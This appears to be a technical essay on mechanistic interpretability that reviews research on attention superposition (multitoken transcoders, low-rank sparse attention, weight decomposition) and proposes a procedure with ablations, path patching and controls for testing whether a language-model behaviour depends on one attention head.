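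A more basic objection in the comments on the post is that a one-layer attention model is not really a set of skip-trigrams, so a researcher who describes it as one may be looking for the wrong features. The model's true algorithm might be simple when described another way, in which case the features would look scattered only because the researcher chose them badly. The same worry applies to language models, where nobody knows the correct list of features in advance.

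### Letting one feature use several heads

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe their search for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting.

They first trained a replacement attention layer with many more heads than the original, using the nuclear-norm penalty to keep each head simple. Some of the new heads implemented single skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction. But the results were always messy, and their best guess is that they had not optimised the training well.

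They made more progress with a multitoken transcoder. An ordinary transcoder is an auxiliary network that predicts a component's output from its input, using a small number of active features. It handles one position at a time. The multitoken version also moves information between positions, in three steps:

1. At each source position, an encoder computes how active each feature is.
2. Each feature has a head-loading vector, which contains one number per head. The transcoder multiplies the original heads' attention patterns by these numbers and adds them up, then uses the combined pattern to move the feature's activity to later positions.
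3. At the destination, a decoder writes along the feature's output direction in proportion to the activity that has arrived.

The combined pattern has the same form as the inner sum in the toy model. If all the loadings are positive, it also matches the definition of a duplicate family. But loadings can be negative, and many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what these features are for. Some of them may not need two attention heads, because the transcoder can also use a built-in pattern in which each token attends only to itself.

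One of the transcoders' 100,000 features responded to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction, and often several of them had almost identical head-loading vectors. Other groups with similar loadings tracked the position within a clause or predicted delimiters. Features within a group have nearly the same attention pattern and differ mainly in the information they move.

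The group sizes followed a smooth power law over a wide range, although the team had expected two kinds of group, small ones for skip-trigrams and large ones for copying. A set of heads may therefore share one pattern and move anything from a single direction to a large part of the residual stream.

### The cost of allowing only one head

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only the head with its largest loading. At equal error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse on inspection and more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. The team treated this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

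The unrestricted transcoder can represent everything the single-head version can, so with equally good training it must fit at least as well. The size of the difference is therefore the only informative part of this result.

Suppose a feature's true loadings are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three heads with different attention patterns. A single-head transcoder needs three active features to reproduce it, but if the patterns were identical, one feature with a loading of 1 would be enough. A large increase in active features when each is restricted to one head therefore suggests that the heads' patterns differ in ways that matter. It also makes it less likely that the spreading comes only from the freedom to exchange OV weights between heads with equal patterns.

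But the comparison doesn't show that the three heads together do something that can't be attributed to any one of them. Each might copy the same information from a different place, with a pattern that makes sense on its own. The comparison would give similar results for heads like these and for heads whose patterns make sense only when combined.

The training method could also partly explain why the single-head version needs more features. The choice of head for each feature is all-or-nothing, and a feature that settles on a poor head early in training may never switch. One could measure this effect by running the same comparison on an artificial attention layer in which every feature belongs to one head. If the single-head version still needed twice as many features there, needing twice as many in the language model would be weak evidence that the model's features are spread over several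 heads. Jermyn and colleagues don't report such a control.

In another experiment, they tried to explain attention patterns by learning features of the queries and keys for all the heads in a layer at once. About a thousand induction features provided almost all of the explanation. When they left the signs unrestricted, the remaining features had weights on several heads but tended to cancel, with half raising attention scores and half lowering them, so they had almost no net effect. A feature that spans heads can therefore be an artefact of the fitting. This objection is weaker for the transcoder result, because the extra freedom there did reduce the error.

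A multitoken transcoder takes the attention patterns from the model but learns its own encoder and decoder, so it never uses the original OV weights. The loadings describe a good approximation to what the layer does, but a researcher would have to examine W_OV to find what each head contributes.

### Sharing across layers

A single-layer transcoder can't detect a feature that heads in different layers share. To look for such features, Jermyn and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on value vectors from the same kind of 18-layer model: one on all the heads in layer 4, one on all those in layer 10, and one on both layers together. They chose layers 4 and 10 because these had the clearest induction heads. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. The team considers this significant evidence for attention representations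 that span layers.

We would expect a saving of about half if the two layers had access to the same information. If a position contains the word "Paris", heads in both layers can read that fact. Two separate autoencoders would each need a feature for it, while a joint autoencoder would need only one. The saving doesn't show whether the heads attend to "Paris" at the same times, or write along the same direction when they do. Two layers chosen for their similar induction heads are also more likely than most pairs to read the same information.

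The joint autoencoder offers a simple way to assign features to heads. Each feature's decoder vector has one block of numbers per head, and the norm of a block gives that head's share of the feature. Researchers have used the same method with autoencoders trained on the mixed value vectors just before the output matrix.

Like the pruning scores that Kim tested, this measure changes when a head's value and output matrices are rescaled. If two heads have blocks of equal length, doubling the first head's value matrix and halving its output matrix does not change what the head computes, but it raises the head's share from half to two thirds. The public models Kim examined were only mildly unbalanced, so the error may often be small. Multiplying each block by its head's output matrix before measuring its length would remove the error.

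An autoencoder trained on attention outputs lets one calculate more directly how much each head contributes to a feature on a given prompt, because the feature's activation before the threshold is a linear function of the heads' outputs. He and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used autoencoders to find features with contributions from several heads. However, Jermyn and colleagues note that each head's share varies from one prompt to another, so the feature has no fixed assignment to heads. This is one reason they prefer the multitoken transcoder.

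### A layer of thousands of small heads

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, developed by He and colleagues, puts the idea of a replacement layer into practice. Each small head in the replacement reads one direction and writes one direction. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 original heads in a layer, with 64 active at each position. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replace the 32 original heads in a layer.

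Giving every small head its own query and key weights would have taken too much compute. In the Pythia replacement, groups of 64 heads share these weights, so each layer has 96 independent attention patterns. Some groups contain heads with related functions, but others have no obvious theme. He and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this sharing, it is uncertain whether the small heads can be understood independently.

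They then expressed each small head's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs, averaged over more than a million tokens. For each small head, they counted the fewest original heads needed to account for 90% of it:

- One original head was enough for about half of the small heads.
- Two were needed for about a quarter.
- Three were needed for about an eighth, and more than three for the remaining eighth.

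The main text of their paper gives a lower figure, about 25%, for the share of small heads that draw on several original heads. That matches the share needing three or more in the full breakdown, where about half need at least two.

These figures imply an average of about 1.9 original heads per feature, or slightly more. A dictionary that stored a separate copy of each feature for each of its heads would therefore be about twice as large, which is at the low end of the range that Jermyn and colleagues measured. The agreement is only rough, because the models and methods differ and the average counts rare features as much as common ones. But it suggests that both results could come from many features with two or three heads each, without every feature being spread widely.

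One small head performs induction for the word "you". It makes the model more likely to predict "you" when the current token resembles one that came before an earlier "you", such as "thank". Its output comes almost equally from original heads 0 and 7 in layer 5, although on induction in general the measured contribution is 4.00 for head 0 and 0.62 for head 7. Averaging over the whole task therefore understates head 7's role for this word.

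The method is less reliable when several original heads write in similar directions, because many different combinations of them fit almost equally well and small errors can change how much is attributed to each. The 90% threshold also matters, since a feature with shares of 88% and 12% counts as belonging to two heads. In the tests that compared ways of setting the query and key weights, the replacement left about 11% of the variance unexplained.

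In those tests, when He and colleagues fixed the replacement layer's query and key weights to those of the original heads, the unexplained variance rose only from 11.3% to 12.4%. They emphasise that this is worse, but it also means that most of what the replacement layer does requires no new attention patterns, only different combinations of what the existing patterns move.

Even after this separation, one behaviour may need several features. For the prompt "36+62=", He et al. found three small heads that carry information about the first number. These heads are in the replacement layer for Llama-3.1-8B, not in the original model. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Each head has a clear description, so in the terms used for OV circuits, they are complementary readers.

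### Dividing the weights themselves

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the need for a replacement layer by breaking up the model's own weights. They trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which has six heads per layer and 128 numbers in each value vector. They then wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

```
W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ
```

Each subcomponent reads along one vector, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. A matrix may have more subcomponents than its rank, so the subcomponents are not singular directions.

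A second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance at every position, as a number between 0 and 1. Zero means that removing the subcomponent there, fully or partly, doesn't change the model's output. Training favours having few important subcomponents, but the output must stay the same whichever of the others are removed, even in the most damaging combinations an optimiser can find.

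This strict requirement matters when heads cancel each other out. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A method that only tested removing both would discard them. Under this requirement, both count as important, so a large cancellation between heads should remain visible.

The decomposition found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 are necessary at each position. Attention layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) had 15 subcomponents for queries, 48 for keys, 226 for values and 97 for outputs. Nearly all the query and key subcomponents had some weight in every head, and the value and output subcomponents were similarly spread across heads. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the weights alone as only suggestive evidence of shared computation.

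That caution is justified because they decomposed the matrices for all six heads together, and the training penalty depends on how many subcomponents are important. If two heads read the same direction on the same texts, one subcomponent that covers both incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. The method therefore favours descriptions that span heads whenever the heads have something in common, whether or not they depend on each other.

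### One query-key pair in many heads

Attention to the previous token is the clearest example. Head 1 in layer 1 (L1H1) does this most, placing about 60% of its attention on the preceding position, but most heads in the layer do it to some degree.

For the query and key matrices, the subcomponents give an exact way to divide an attention score, apart from a small part of the weights that they don't capture. If c is a query subcomponent and k is a key subcomponent, their contribution to the score in head h is

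```
(V_c · x_i) × (U_c^h · R U_k^h) × (V_k · x_j)
```

The matrix R depends on the distance between the positions. All the heads share the first and last factors, which measure what the subcomponents read from the residual stream. The middle factor differs between heads, so the same pair can have a strong effect in one head and a weak one in another.

Query subcomponent 316 is important on 96.7% of tokens, and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%. Since they are active almost everywhere, they do little to distinguish one word from another, and their interaction depends mainly on the distance between tokens. The interaction is strongest for nearby tokens and occurs in several heads at once.

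Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing query subcomponents one at a time. Removing 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing any of the others had little effect. But 316 also interacts with key subcomponents other than 329, so this test alone doesn't show that the pair is responsible. They then subtracted only the pair's contribution to the attention scores on individual prompts, and this also destroyed the attention to recent tokens. This is good causal evidence that several heads share one mechanism that determines where they attend.

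Bushnaq and colleagues got a different result when they compared the same heads' OV circuits using the data-weighted similarity measure. They left out L1H4, which seemed uninvolved. The heads' read and write subspaces were both about as similar as random ones, with the read subspaces if anything slightly less similar and the write subspaces slightly more. They suggest that the heads may carry different information about the same token, because one head can't read enough of it alone. Elhage and colleagues had given the same reason for a model to use several heads with one attention pattern.

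The paper calls these subspaces "non-overlapping" in a section heading, but its result shows only that they overlap about as much as random subspaces would. For heads of this size, two random subspaces have an expected similarity of 0.143 before weighting by the data, and 1,000 simulated pairs gave the same average.

The measure isn't specific to previous-token attention either. Bushnaq and colleagues weighted it by the positions where key subcomponent 329 is important, but that includes almost every position, so the result describes what these heads can read and write on text in general.

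### Looking back to punctuation

A second behaviour allows a more selective comparison. Query subcomponent 316 also interacts with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the", and is important on only 16% of tokens. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, which could help the model close a bracket or continue a list.

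The heads attend over different distances. L1H4 can attend to boundaries many tokens away, L1H0 and L1H5 attend to closer ones, and L1H2 responds weakly and only to very recent ones. L1H1 attends more to the current token when that token is a boundary. One pair of subcomponents produces a different range in each head, so even the attention pattern is only partly shared.

When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the OV comparison using only boundary tokens, the heads still didn't read from very similar subspaces, but they wrote to somewhat more similar ones than chance would predict. Nobody has established what later layers do with this information, and the researchers didn't intervene on the OV circuits in either case to see whether the heads' outputs could replace one another.

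At least one behaviour in the layer is spread over fewer heads. Another query subcomponent, 308, becomes important on verbs such as "is" and "seems" after "it" or "there", and interacts mainly with two key subcomponents, almost entirely in L1H3 and to a lesser extent in L1H5. The value subcomponents that tend to accompany these keys still have weight in many heads, so the narrower attention pattern doesn't show that the OV side is local to L1H3.

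All three examples come from one layer of a small model, and the decomposition isn't unique. When Bushnaq and colleagues reran the method with a different random seed, the closest matches between subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The runs agreed far more than chance but didn't recover the same set of subcomponents. The researchers suspect many equally good decompositions may exist. The requirement about removing unimportant subcomponents is also only partly met, because a long enough search still found combinations that severely damaged the output.

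### Shared attention, separate values

The Anthropic results suggest that several heads often move the same feature, while the Goodfire results suggest that heads with a shared attention pattern mostly move different things. These findings are compatible, partly because the two groups measured different quantities.

A multitoken transcoder represents one read direction and one write direction at a time. The Goodfire comparison averages over everything a head can read or write, so, like the Projection Kernel, it can miss a single shared direction. Suppose two heads in the Goodfire model have exactly one write direction in common and are otherwise unrelated. If each uses its 128 write dimensions equally, the expected similarity is

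```
unrelated heads:           128 / 768                  = 0.167
one direction in common:   (1 + 127² / 767) / 128     = 0.172
```

The baseline is a little higher than 0.143 because these idealised heads use all their dimensions equally. One shared direction raises the similarity by only 0.005, while ten would raise it to 0.22. Low average overlap is therefore evidence against two heads being near copies, but a small family of heads that all write along u could easily go undetected.

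The appendix to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that heads do share some directions. For each head in layer 1, it ranks the value subcomponents by how strongly the head's OV circuit responds to them. A subcomponent that detects punctuation and symbols is in the top five for all six heads, as is one that separates words like "the" from words with more content. The heads can therefore share their most prominent read directions even though their read subspaces as a whole are no more alike than expected by chance. Part of this agreement may come from the ranking, which gives higher scores to subcomponents with large weights overall.

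Sharing is more uneven on the write side. An output subcomponent for punctuation and technical syntax is in the top five for four heads. L1H1, the main previous-token head, shares none of its top five with any other head.

Heads that share an attention pattern also don't necessarily share an OV circuit. In the transcoder results, many features have the same head loadings but move different information. If five heads all attend to the previous token, one might carry its grammatical role and another its topic. A behaviour that depends only on topic could then be local to one head. Conversely, heads can attend to different positions and write along the same direction, as the two heads in the "keep" example do when they raise "track".

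One of the Goodfire experiments does concern a single write direction. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The largest positive contribution comes from one output subcomponent in layer 3, and when Bushnaq and colleagues removed it, the top prediction changed to "his". Like every output subcomponent, it writes along one vector but reads from the stacked value vectors of all the heads:

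```
write at i = U_c Σ_h (V_c^h · z_i^h)
```

Here z_i^h is the mixed value vector of head h at position i, and V_c^h is the part of V_c that reads from it. Each term in the sum is one head's contribution, so deciding whether the circuit is local requires knowing the terms separately. Removing the subcomponent deletes all six terms at once, so the prediction would change in the same way whether one head supplied the whole signal or each head supplied a sixth.

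## A test for locality

To test whether the prediction of "her" after "The princess lost" depends on one head, a researcher has to remove each head's contribution separately, remove all the contributions at once, and compare the results. The procedure below does this for any behaviour with a write direction u. It combines published techniques but is not an established protocol, and none of the studies cited here has carried out all of it.

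### Choosing the score and the direction

The researcher should choose the prompts and a score before looking at any heads. A difference between two logits is a better score than accuracy, which can hide large changes. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from OLMoE 1B-7B. On indirect object prompts, removing five heads that attend to the repeated name changed accuracy by less than one percentage point but lowered the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

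Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, which limits the measured effect of removing several heads together. In Pythia 1B, Xu found five heads that interfered with recalling which of two people lives in which city. Removing any one raised accuracy from 49% by 13 to 23 points, and removing all five raised it by 37. Xu describes group effects as roughly the sum of individual effects, but the individual gains here add up to more than 65 points, and accuracy could have risen by at most 51.

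The direction u must come from outside the head under test. If a researcher used the strongest singular write direction of head k, head k would rank near the top whatever the behaviour. Using the difference between the average residual streams on two kinds of prompt causes a milder form of this problem, because the stream after head k contains that head's output. Better sources are the unembedding vectors of the two candidate answers, a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on other text, or the weights of a later component that reads the result. If the candidate answers change from prompt to prompt, u changes with them.

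### Ranking the heads

The next step is to compute each head's contribution c_h on every prompt and rank the heads by the average size of c_h, regardless of sign.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used a ranking of this kind to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text. The question shares little wording with the relevant passage, so the model has to connect the two by meaning. If the passage has n of the N available tokens, and u is the unembedding vector of the correct answer token, the score of head h is

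```
Σ_{j in passage} A^h_ij (r_h · x_j)  −  n/(N − n) × Σ_{j elsewhere} A^h_ij (r_h · x_j)
```

averaged over prompts and answer tokens. Subtracting the second sum removes any push towards the answer that the head would give from anywhere in the text.

In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gema and colleagues replaced the write with the attention weight alone in the same formula, disabling the top 50 heads reduced the overlap only to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only ranking had the larger effect. Disabling its top 20 heads reduced the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the ranking by the write. Ranking by the write usually helps, but not always. Like all direct logit attribution, the formula misses indirect effects.

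### Naming the family

The researcher then chooses a threshold that defines the family. For example, the family could be the smallest set of heads that accounts for 90% of the sum of |c_h| over all heads. The researcher should select the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another, because with hundreds of heads some will rank highly by chance. Gema and colleagues tested their selected heads on 800 new prompts.

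Testing on new prompts from the same template may not be enough. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 small uses markedly different circuits for indirect object prompts depending on the order of the two names. Pythia-160M was more sensitive to small changes in wording. If the largest contributors change with the template, the researcher should treat each template as a separate behaviour.

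When the behaviour is a later head's attention, u must come from that head's QK circuit. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, did this in GPT-2 small by splitting the later head's QK matrix into singular directions. Leaving aside biases and normalisation, the attention score becomes a sum of separate terms:

```
score_ij = Σ_m σ_m (p_m · x_i)(q_m · x_j)
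```

Each p_m is a direction the head reads at the destination, q_m is the paired direction it reads at the source, and σ_m is the strength of the pair. When a head attended strongly, 20 or fewer of the 64 terms usually supplied most of the score. The directions in those terms replace u, and an earlier head's contribution is what it writes along them. For the name mover L10H0, one earlier head, L8H6, stood out, while for L9H9, L8H6, L7H3 and L7H9 all did. Name movers may therefore differ in whether their attention depends mainly on one earlier head's output or on several.

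In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) developed this into a general problem called attention-causal communication. They look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to a token if those components had not written to that subspace. A 2026 method by Franco and colleagues starts from the components that directly affect the logit direction of interest. For each head in the trace, it removes earlier writes in order of estimated importance until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

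The smallest such set may leave out most of a family. Suppose three heads contribute 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 to another head's attention score, and that head stops attending if the total falls below 2.5. Removing the first contribution leaves 1.9, so the smallest set contains one head even though all three contribute almost equally. Testing for locality therefore requires the full list of contributions.

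### Removing the write along u

To remove head k's write along u, replace its OV matrix with

```
(I − u uᵀ) W_OV^k
```

The matrix u uᵀ picks out the part of a vector along u, so subtracting it from the identity matrix I gives a matrix that removes that part and keeps the rest. The edit makes the head's effective read vector zero without changing what the head writes in other directions. If the head has a bias on its values, it also writes a constant vector, and applying the same edit to W_O^k removes the part of that constant along u too.

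The same edit on the head's output is

```
h → h − (u · h) u            remove the write
h → h − (u · h) u + m u      replace it with its average, m
```

The first version measures everything the head contributes along u, while the second measures only how that contribution differs from the head's average on a reference set of prompts. A researcher should use the same version throughout and, if the score depends only on the last position, apply it only at that position.

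The procedure has four kinds of removal run:

1. Remove u from head k.
2. Remove u from each other member of the family, one at a time.
3. Remove u from the whole family.
4. Remove u from every member except k, to see what head k's write can do without the others.

In models with grouped-query attention, the edit must be made to each head's output or to that head's block of W_O, because changing a value vector would alter the output of every query head in the group.

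Gema and colleagues avoided this problem differently, by replacing each selected head's query vector with an average one. This affects one query head at a time, but it changes where the head attends and leaves its OV matrix unchanged. Their experiment therefore tests whether the whole head matters for retrieval and can't isolate the head's write along u.

### Separating direct effects from later responses

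Path patching separates the direct effect of an edit from the responses of later layers. In its general form, it has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every component.
2. Run it on a second prompt, or with an edit, and record the new output of the head under study.
3. Insert that output into the original run, hold the other components at their recorded values, and measure the change at a chosen receiver, such as the logits or one later head.

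Published versions of the test differ in what they hold constant and in how finely they divide the model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) applies path patching to the attention modules of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and ignores any change the patch makes to attention patterns. This method and a second one, which disables attention over a window of layers, both identify the middle layers. Results for a layer or a window of layers can't show what each head inside it contributes.

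For the removal of u, with the logits as the receiver, the fixed run needs only a subtraction. Let w be the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, so that u = w/‖w‖, and let s be the recorded factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream. Removing head k's write lowers the logit difference by

```
cost of removing head k = c_k ‖w‖ / s
```

Suppose a model's logit for "Anna" is 4.0 higher than its logit for "Tom", and the family consists of three heads in one layer. The table shows how much each removal lowers this difference when later components can change, and when they and the normalisation factor stay fixed.

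| Write removed | Free run | Fixed run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Head 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All three | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

In the free runs, the effects of removing each head alone add up to 1.5, but removing the heads together has an effect of 2.2. In the fixed runs, the separate effects are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, which add up to the joint effect of 3.0, so the gap in the free runs does not show that the heads work together in some special way.

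That agreement isn't evidence that the heads are independent. Every cost in a fixed run is a contribution along u multiplied by the same constant, so the costs of any set of heads must add up, both for head-local behaviour and for each kind of family.

The last column measures how much later components compensate for a removal, including the effect of renormalising the stream. They offset 0.5 after each single removal, or 1.5 in total, but only 0.8 after the joint removal. The difference of 0.7 equals the amount by which the effect of the joint removal in the free runs exceeds the sum of the single-removal effects. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs, so the apparent interaction between them comes entirely from later in the model.

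The behaviour is not local to one head, because head 1, the largest contributor, accounts for only 1.1 of the 3.0 logit difference. Removing the other family heads' writes while holding everything else fixed would leave a logit difference of 2.1, of which 1.0 comes from outside the family. A free run might give a different figure, so it would have to be measured separately.

Now suppose that, in a fixed run, removing head 1 lowers the difference by 2.8 and removing all three heads lowers it by 3.0. Head 1 then supplies 93% of the family's total, and keeping only its write leaves a difference of 3.8. If the other two heads contribute 0.1 each, the behaviour is head-local. But their contributions could also be 1.2 and −1.0, which add up to the same 0.2, so the researcher has to remove each of them separately too.

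### Exchanging OV matrices

Removal shows how much each head writes, but not whether two heads read the same thing. To test this, a researcher can exchange the OV matrices of two heads in the same layer while holding their attention patterns fixed. The total write along u changes by

```
Σ_j (A¹_ij − A²_ij) ((r_2 − r_1) · x_j)
```

This is zero if the heads have the same read vector. It is also zero if they have the same attention pattern, even when their read vectors differ, so the exchange is uninformative for heads that attend to the same place.

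A one-way copy avoids this problem. Give head 1 the read vector of head 2, rescaled to the length of its own, and leave head 2 alone. Earlier, three heads read different combinations of a mention of France (a), text in French (b) and a Paris landmark (d), with all three features present at strength 1 and a total write of 1. The copy has different results for the three kinds of family:

- Duplicate heads with read vectors 0.4a and 0.3a give the same total as before on every prompt.
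- Complementary heads with read vectors 0.4a and 0.3b also give the same total when all three features are present. Without the mention of France, the copy raises the total from 0.6 to 1.0.
- Collective heads with read vectors 0.5a + 1.5b and 0.5a − 2b change the total from 1 to about −2.2.

The test prompts must include cases where the features occur separately. Under grouped-query attention, exchanging the OV matrices of two heads in the same group exchanges only their output blocks.

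### Predicting writes on new prompts

A researcher can test a claim of locality by using head k's attention pattern and OV weights to calculate c_k on held-out prompts, then comparing c_k with C, the total over all heads.

The informative comparison is with C. The calculation gives head k's own write by the definition of c_k, so that result proves nothing. A stricter test would predict the write from the source tokens without using the recorded stream, much as McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7.

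The comparison needs both a correlation and a slope. The slope is the average change in c_k when C rises by 1, and the slopes of all the heads add up to 1. The table gives the values for the same four sets of read vectors, assuming that a, b and d vary independently by equal amounts and that the three heads always attend to the same source.

| Claim | Slopes of the three heads | Correlations with C |
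|---|---|---|
| Head-local | 0.90; 0.05; 0.05 | 1; 1; 1 |
| Duplicate family | 0.40; 0.30; 0.30 | 1; 1; 1 |
| Complementary family | 0.47; 0.26; 0.26 | 0.69; 0.51; 0.51 |
| Collective family | 0.50; 0.50; 0 | 0.32; 0.24; 0 |

By correlation alone, any one of the duplicate heads would predict the behaviour perfectly, as would a head that supplies only 5% of the total. Fitting a scale factor to c_k before the comparison would also hide how much of the total each head supplies.

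### Controls

Any edit disturbs the model to some extent, so the researcher needs to know what an unrelated edit of the same size would do. One control removes a random direction v from the same head. The researcher draws v at random from the unit vectors in the head's write subspace that are perpendicular to u, and keeps it only if the head writes about as strongly along v as along u.

This control is useful only in the free runs. Because v is perpendicular to u, removing v has no direct effect on the score, so the score in a fixed run stays the same by construction. If removing v in a free run lowers the score as much as removing u does, the result probably reflects general damage.

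Franco and Crovella (2024) ran a similar control. They removed the part of an earlier head's output that a later head uses to set its attention, then compared this with removing the same number of the later head's other singular directions, chosen at random. Nearly all the removals they tested lowered the logit difference on the indirect object task, and doubling the same part of the output raised it. Edits confined to the later head's input typically changed the length of the stream vector by less than 1%.

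A second control uses random sets of heads. Each set should have as many heads as the family, in the same layers and with similar output norms. From each head, the researcher should remove a direction along which it writes about as strongly as the family member it replaces writes along u. Removing u itself would make the comparison too easy, since most heads write little along u.

Matching the layers matters because removing random heads from the same layer can also lower accuracy substantially. For each comparison, Xu drew ten random sets with the same number of heads as the selected set, from the same layers. In OLMo 1B, the five heads selected for continuing sequences such as the days of the week were all in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, while removing five random first-layer heads lowered it by 57.5 on average. On a task about later years in Pythia 1B,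 removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 68.6 points, and removing random ones lowered it by 0.0. Xu did not match the sets for output norm.

Selecting heads by how much they push towards the answer may make the test circular, since removing them should lower the answer's logit whatever their role. Gema and colleagues addressed this concern by disabling the heads with the most negative scores, which had little effect. They interpret these as heads that push towards the answer from outside the relevant passage. But a head that reads the passage and writes against the answer also gets a negative score, and disabling it could help the model. A better control would disable heads that push equally hard towards the answer from elsewhere in the text.

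The researcher should also repeat the removals on unrelated tasks. Gema and colleagues found that the model could still recall facts and do simple arithmetic after they disabled the retrieval heads.

### What each claim predicts

The table applies to fixed runs on held-out prompts. "Total" means the family's total write along u, and the leading head is the one with the largest contribution.

| Test | Head-local | Duplicate family | Complementary family | Collective family |
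|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove u from the leading head | Nearly all of the total disappears | The head's share disappears | The head's share disappears, mainly where its feature is present | The total may fall or rise, by more than its original size |
| Remove u from another member | Almost no change | That head's share disappears | That head's share disappears, on partly different prompts | The total may change greatly in either direction |
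| Remove u from all members | The total disappears | The total disappears | The total disappears | The total disappears |
| Keep only the leading head's write | Nearly all of the total remains | The head's share remains | The write remains mainly where its feature is present | The remaining write does not track the behaviour |
| Exchange OV matrices between heads with different attention patterns | The main write follows the other head's attention | Little change if the heads are equally strong | The total changes when the sources differ | The total changes, often greatly |
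| Copy another member's read vector to the leading head, rescaled | No definite prediction | No change | The total changes when the features occur separately | The total changes, often greatly |
| Predict the total from the leading head | Slope near 1, high correlation | Slope equal to its share, high correlation if attention patterns agree | Moderate correlation | Usually weak correlation |

Joint removal sets the scale for the other tests. It gives the same result under all four claims, so a large drop in performance doesn't show that the heads form a collective family.

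Some results would leave the question undecided:

- The leading head supplies 60% or 70% of the total. Whether this counts as local depends on a threshold, which the researcher should choose in advance.
- The family's total is small compared with the score. Most of the behaviour then reaches the output along another direction or through other components, and the test has examined only a minor part of it.
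- Two features always occur together in the prompts, so duplicate and complementary heads give the same results.
- A control edit costs as much as removing u in the free runs. The family may still write along u, but there is no evidence that the behaviour depends on that write in particular.
- The leading head changes from one set of prompts to the next.
- The separate heads have no apparent description but their sum does, which supports a collective family only provisionally.

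### Single and joint removals in published work

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, comes closest to the required comparison of single and joint removals. The study tested the instruction-tuned models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on several types of question, including questions about digits, such as whether a number was odd or even. For each model and type of question, Quirke selected five heads whose removal hurt performance on that type more than on others. Quirke then set the outputs of every subset of the five to zero and measured how far the log probability of the correct answer fell.

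| Model and questions | Largest single cost | Sum of the five single costs | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, arithmetic | 0.258 | 0.385 | 0.364 |
| Qwen2.5, digits | 0.154 | 0.286 | 0.242 |
| Llama-3, arithmetic | 0.042 | 0.184 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3, digits | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.545 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.877 | 1.062 | 0.951 |
| Mistral, digits | 0.175 | 0.718 | 0.543 |

In all six cases, removing the heads together does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, which is the opposite of the worked example. One possible reason is that some of the heads work in series. If a later head depends on an earlier one, removing the earlier head already causes part of the damage that removing the later one would cause.

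In Llama-3, the five heads for digits seem to act at different stages. Quirke removed a head, then restored its original output either while the model read the question or while it produced the answer. For the first-layer head L0H5, restoring the output during the question repaired all the damage, and restoring it during the answer repaired none. L28H19 showed the reverse. These heads probably don't all write along one answer direction, so they are not a family in the sense used here.

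In Mistral, L0H29 accounts for 92% of the joint damage on arithmetic, which makes this result look the most local, but the head is in the first layer and removing it damaged another type of question almost as much. In Qwen2.5, L23H12 is a better candidate for a local write because it accounts for 71% of the joint damage on arithmetic and acts almost entirely while the model produces the answer. Even so, when Quirke counted wrong answers instead of measuring log probabilities, the damage was 9.2% on arithmetic and up to 10.0% on other questions.

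Quirke also shows that the damage from removing a head does not identify what the head carries. In Qwen2.5, restoring the output of L0H0 during the question repaired 82% of the damage to questions about adding or subtracting times. Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question, which raised the log probability of the addition question's answer by 1.209. The rise was larger, at 1.338, in a control where both questions required the same operation. The head seems to carry general information about the question rather than the instruction to add.

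Joint removals can also have a larger effect than the single ones suggest. In Pythia 1B, Xu tested two groups of heads on the indirect object task. Removing the heads that attend to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points and reversed the model's average preference, from 4.00 to −0.47. Compensation could explain this, as in the worked example, but Xu did not run a fixed version, which would show how much each group writes directly.

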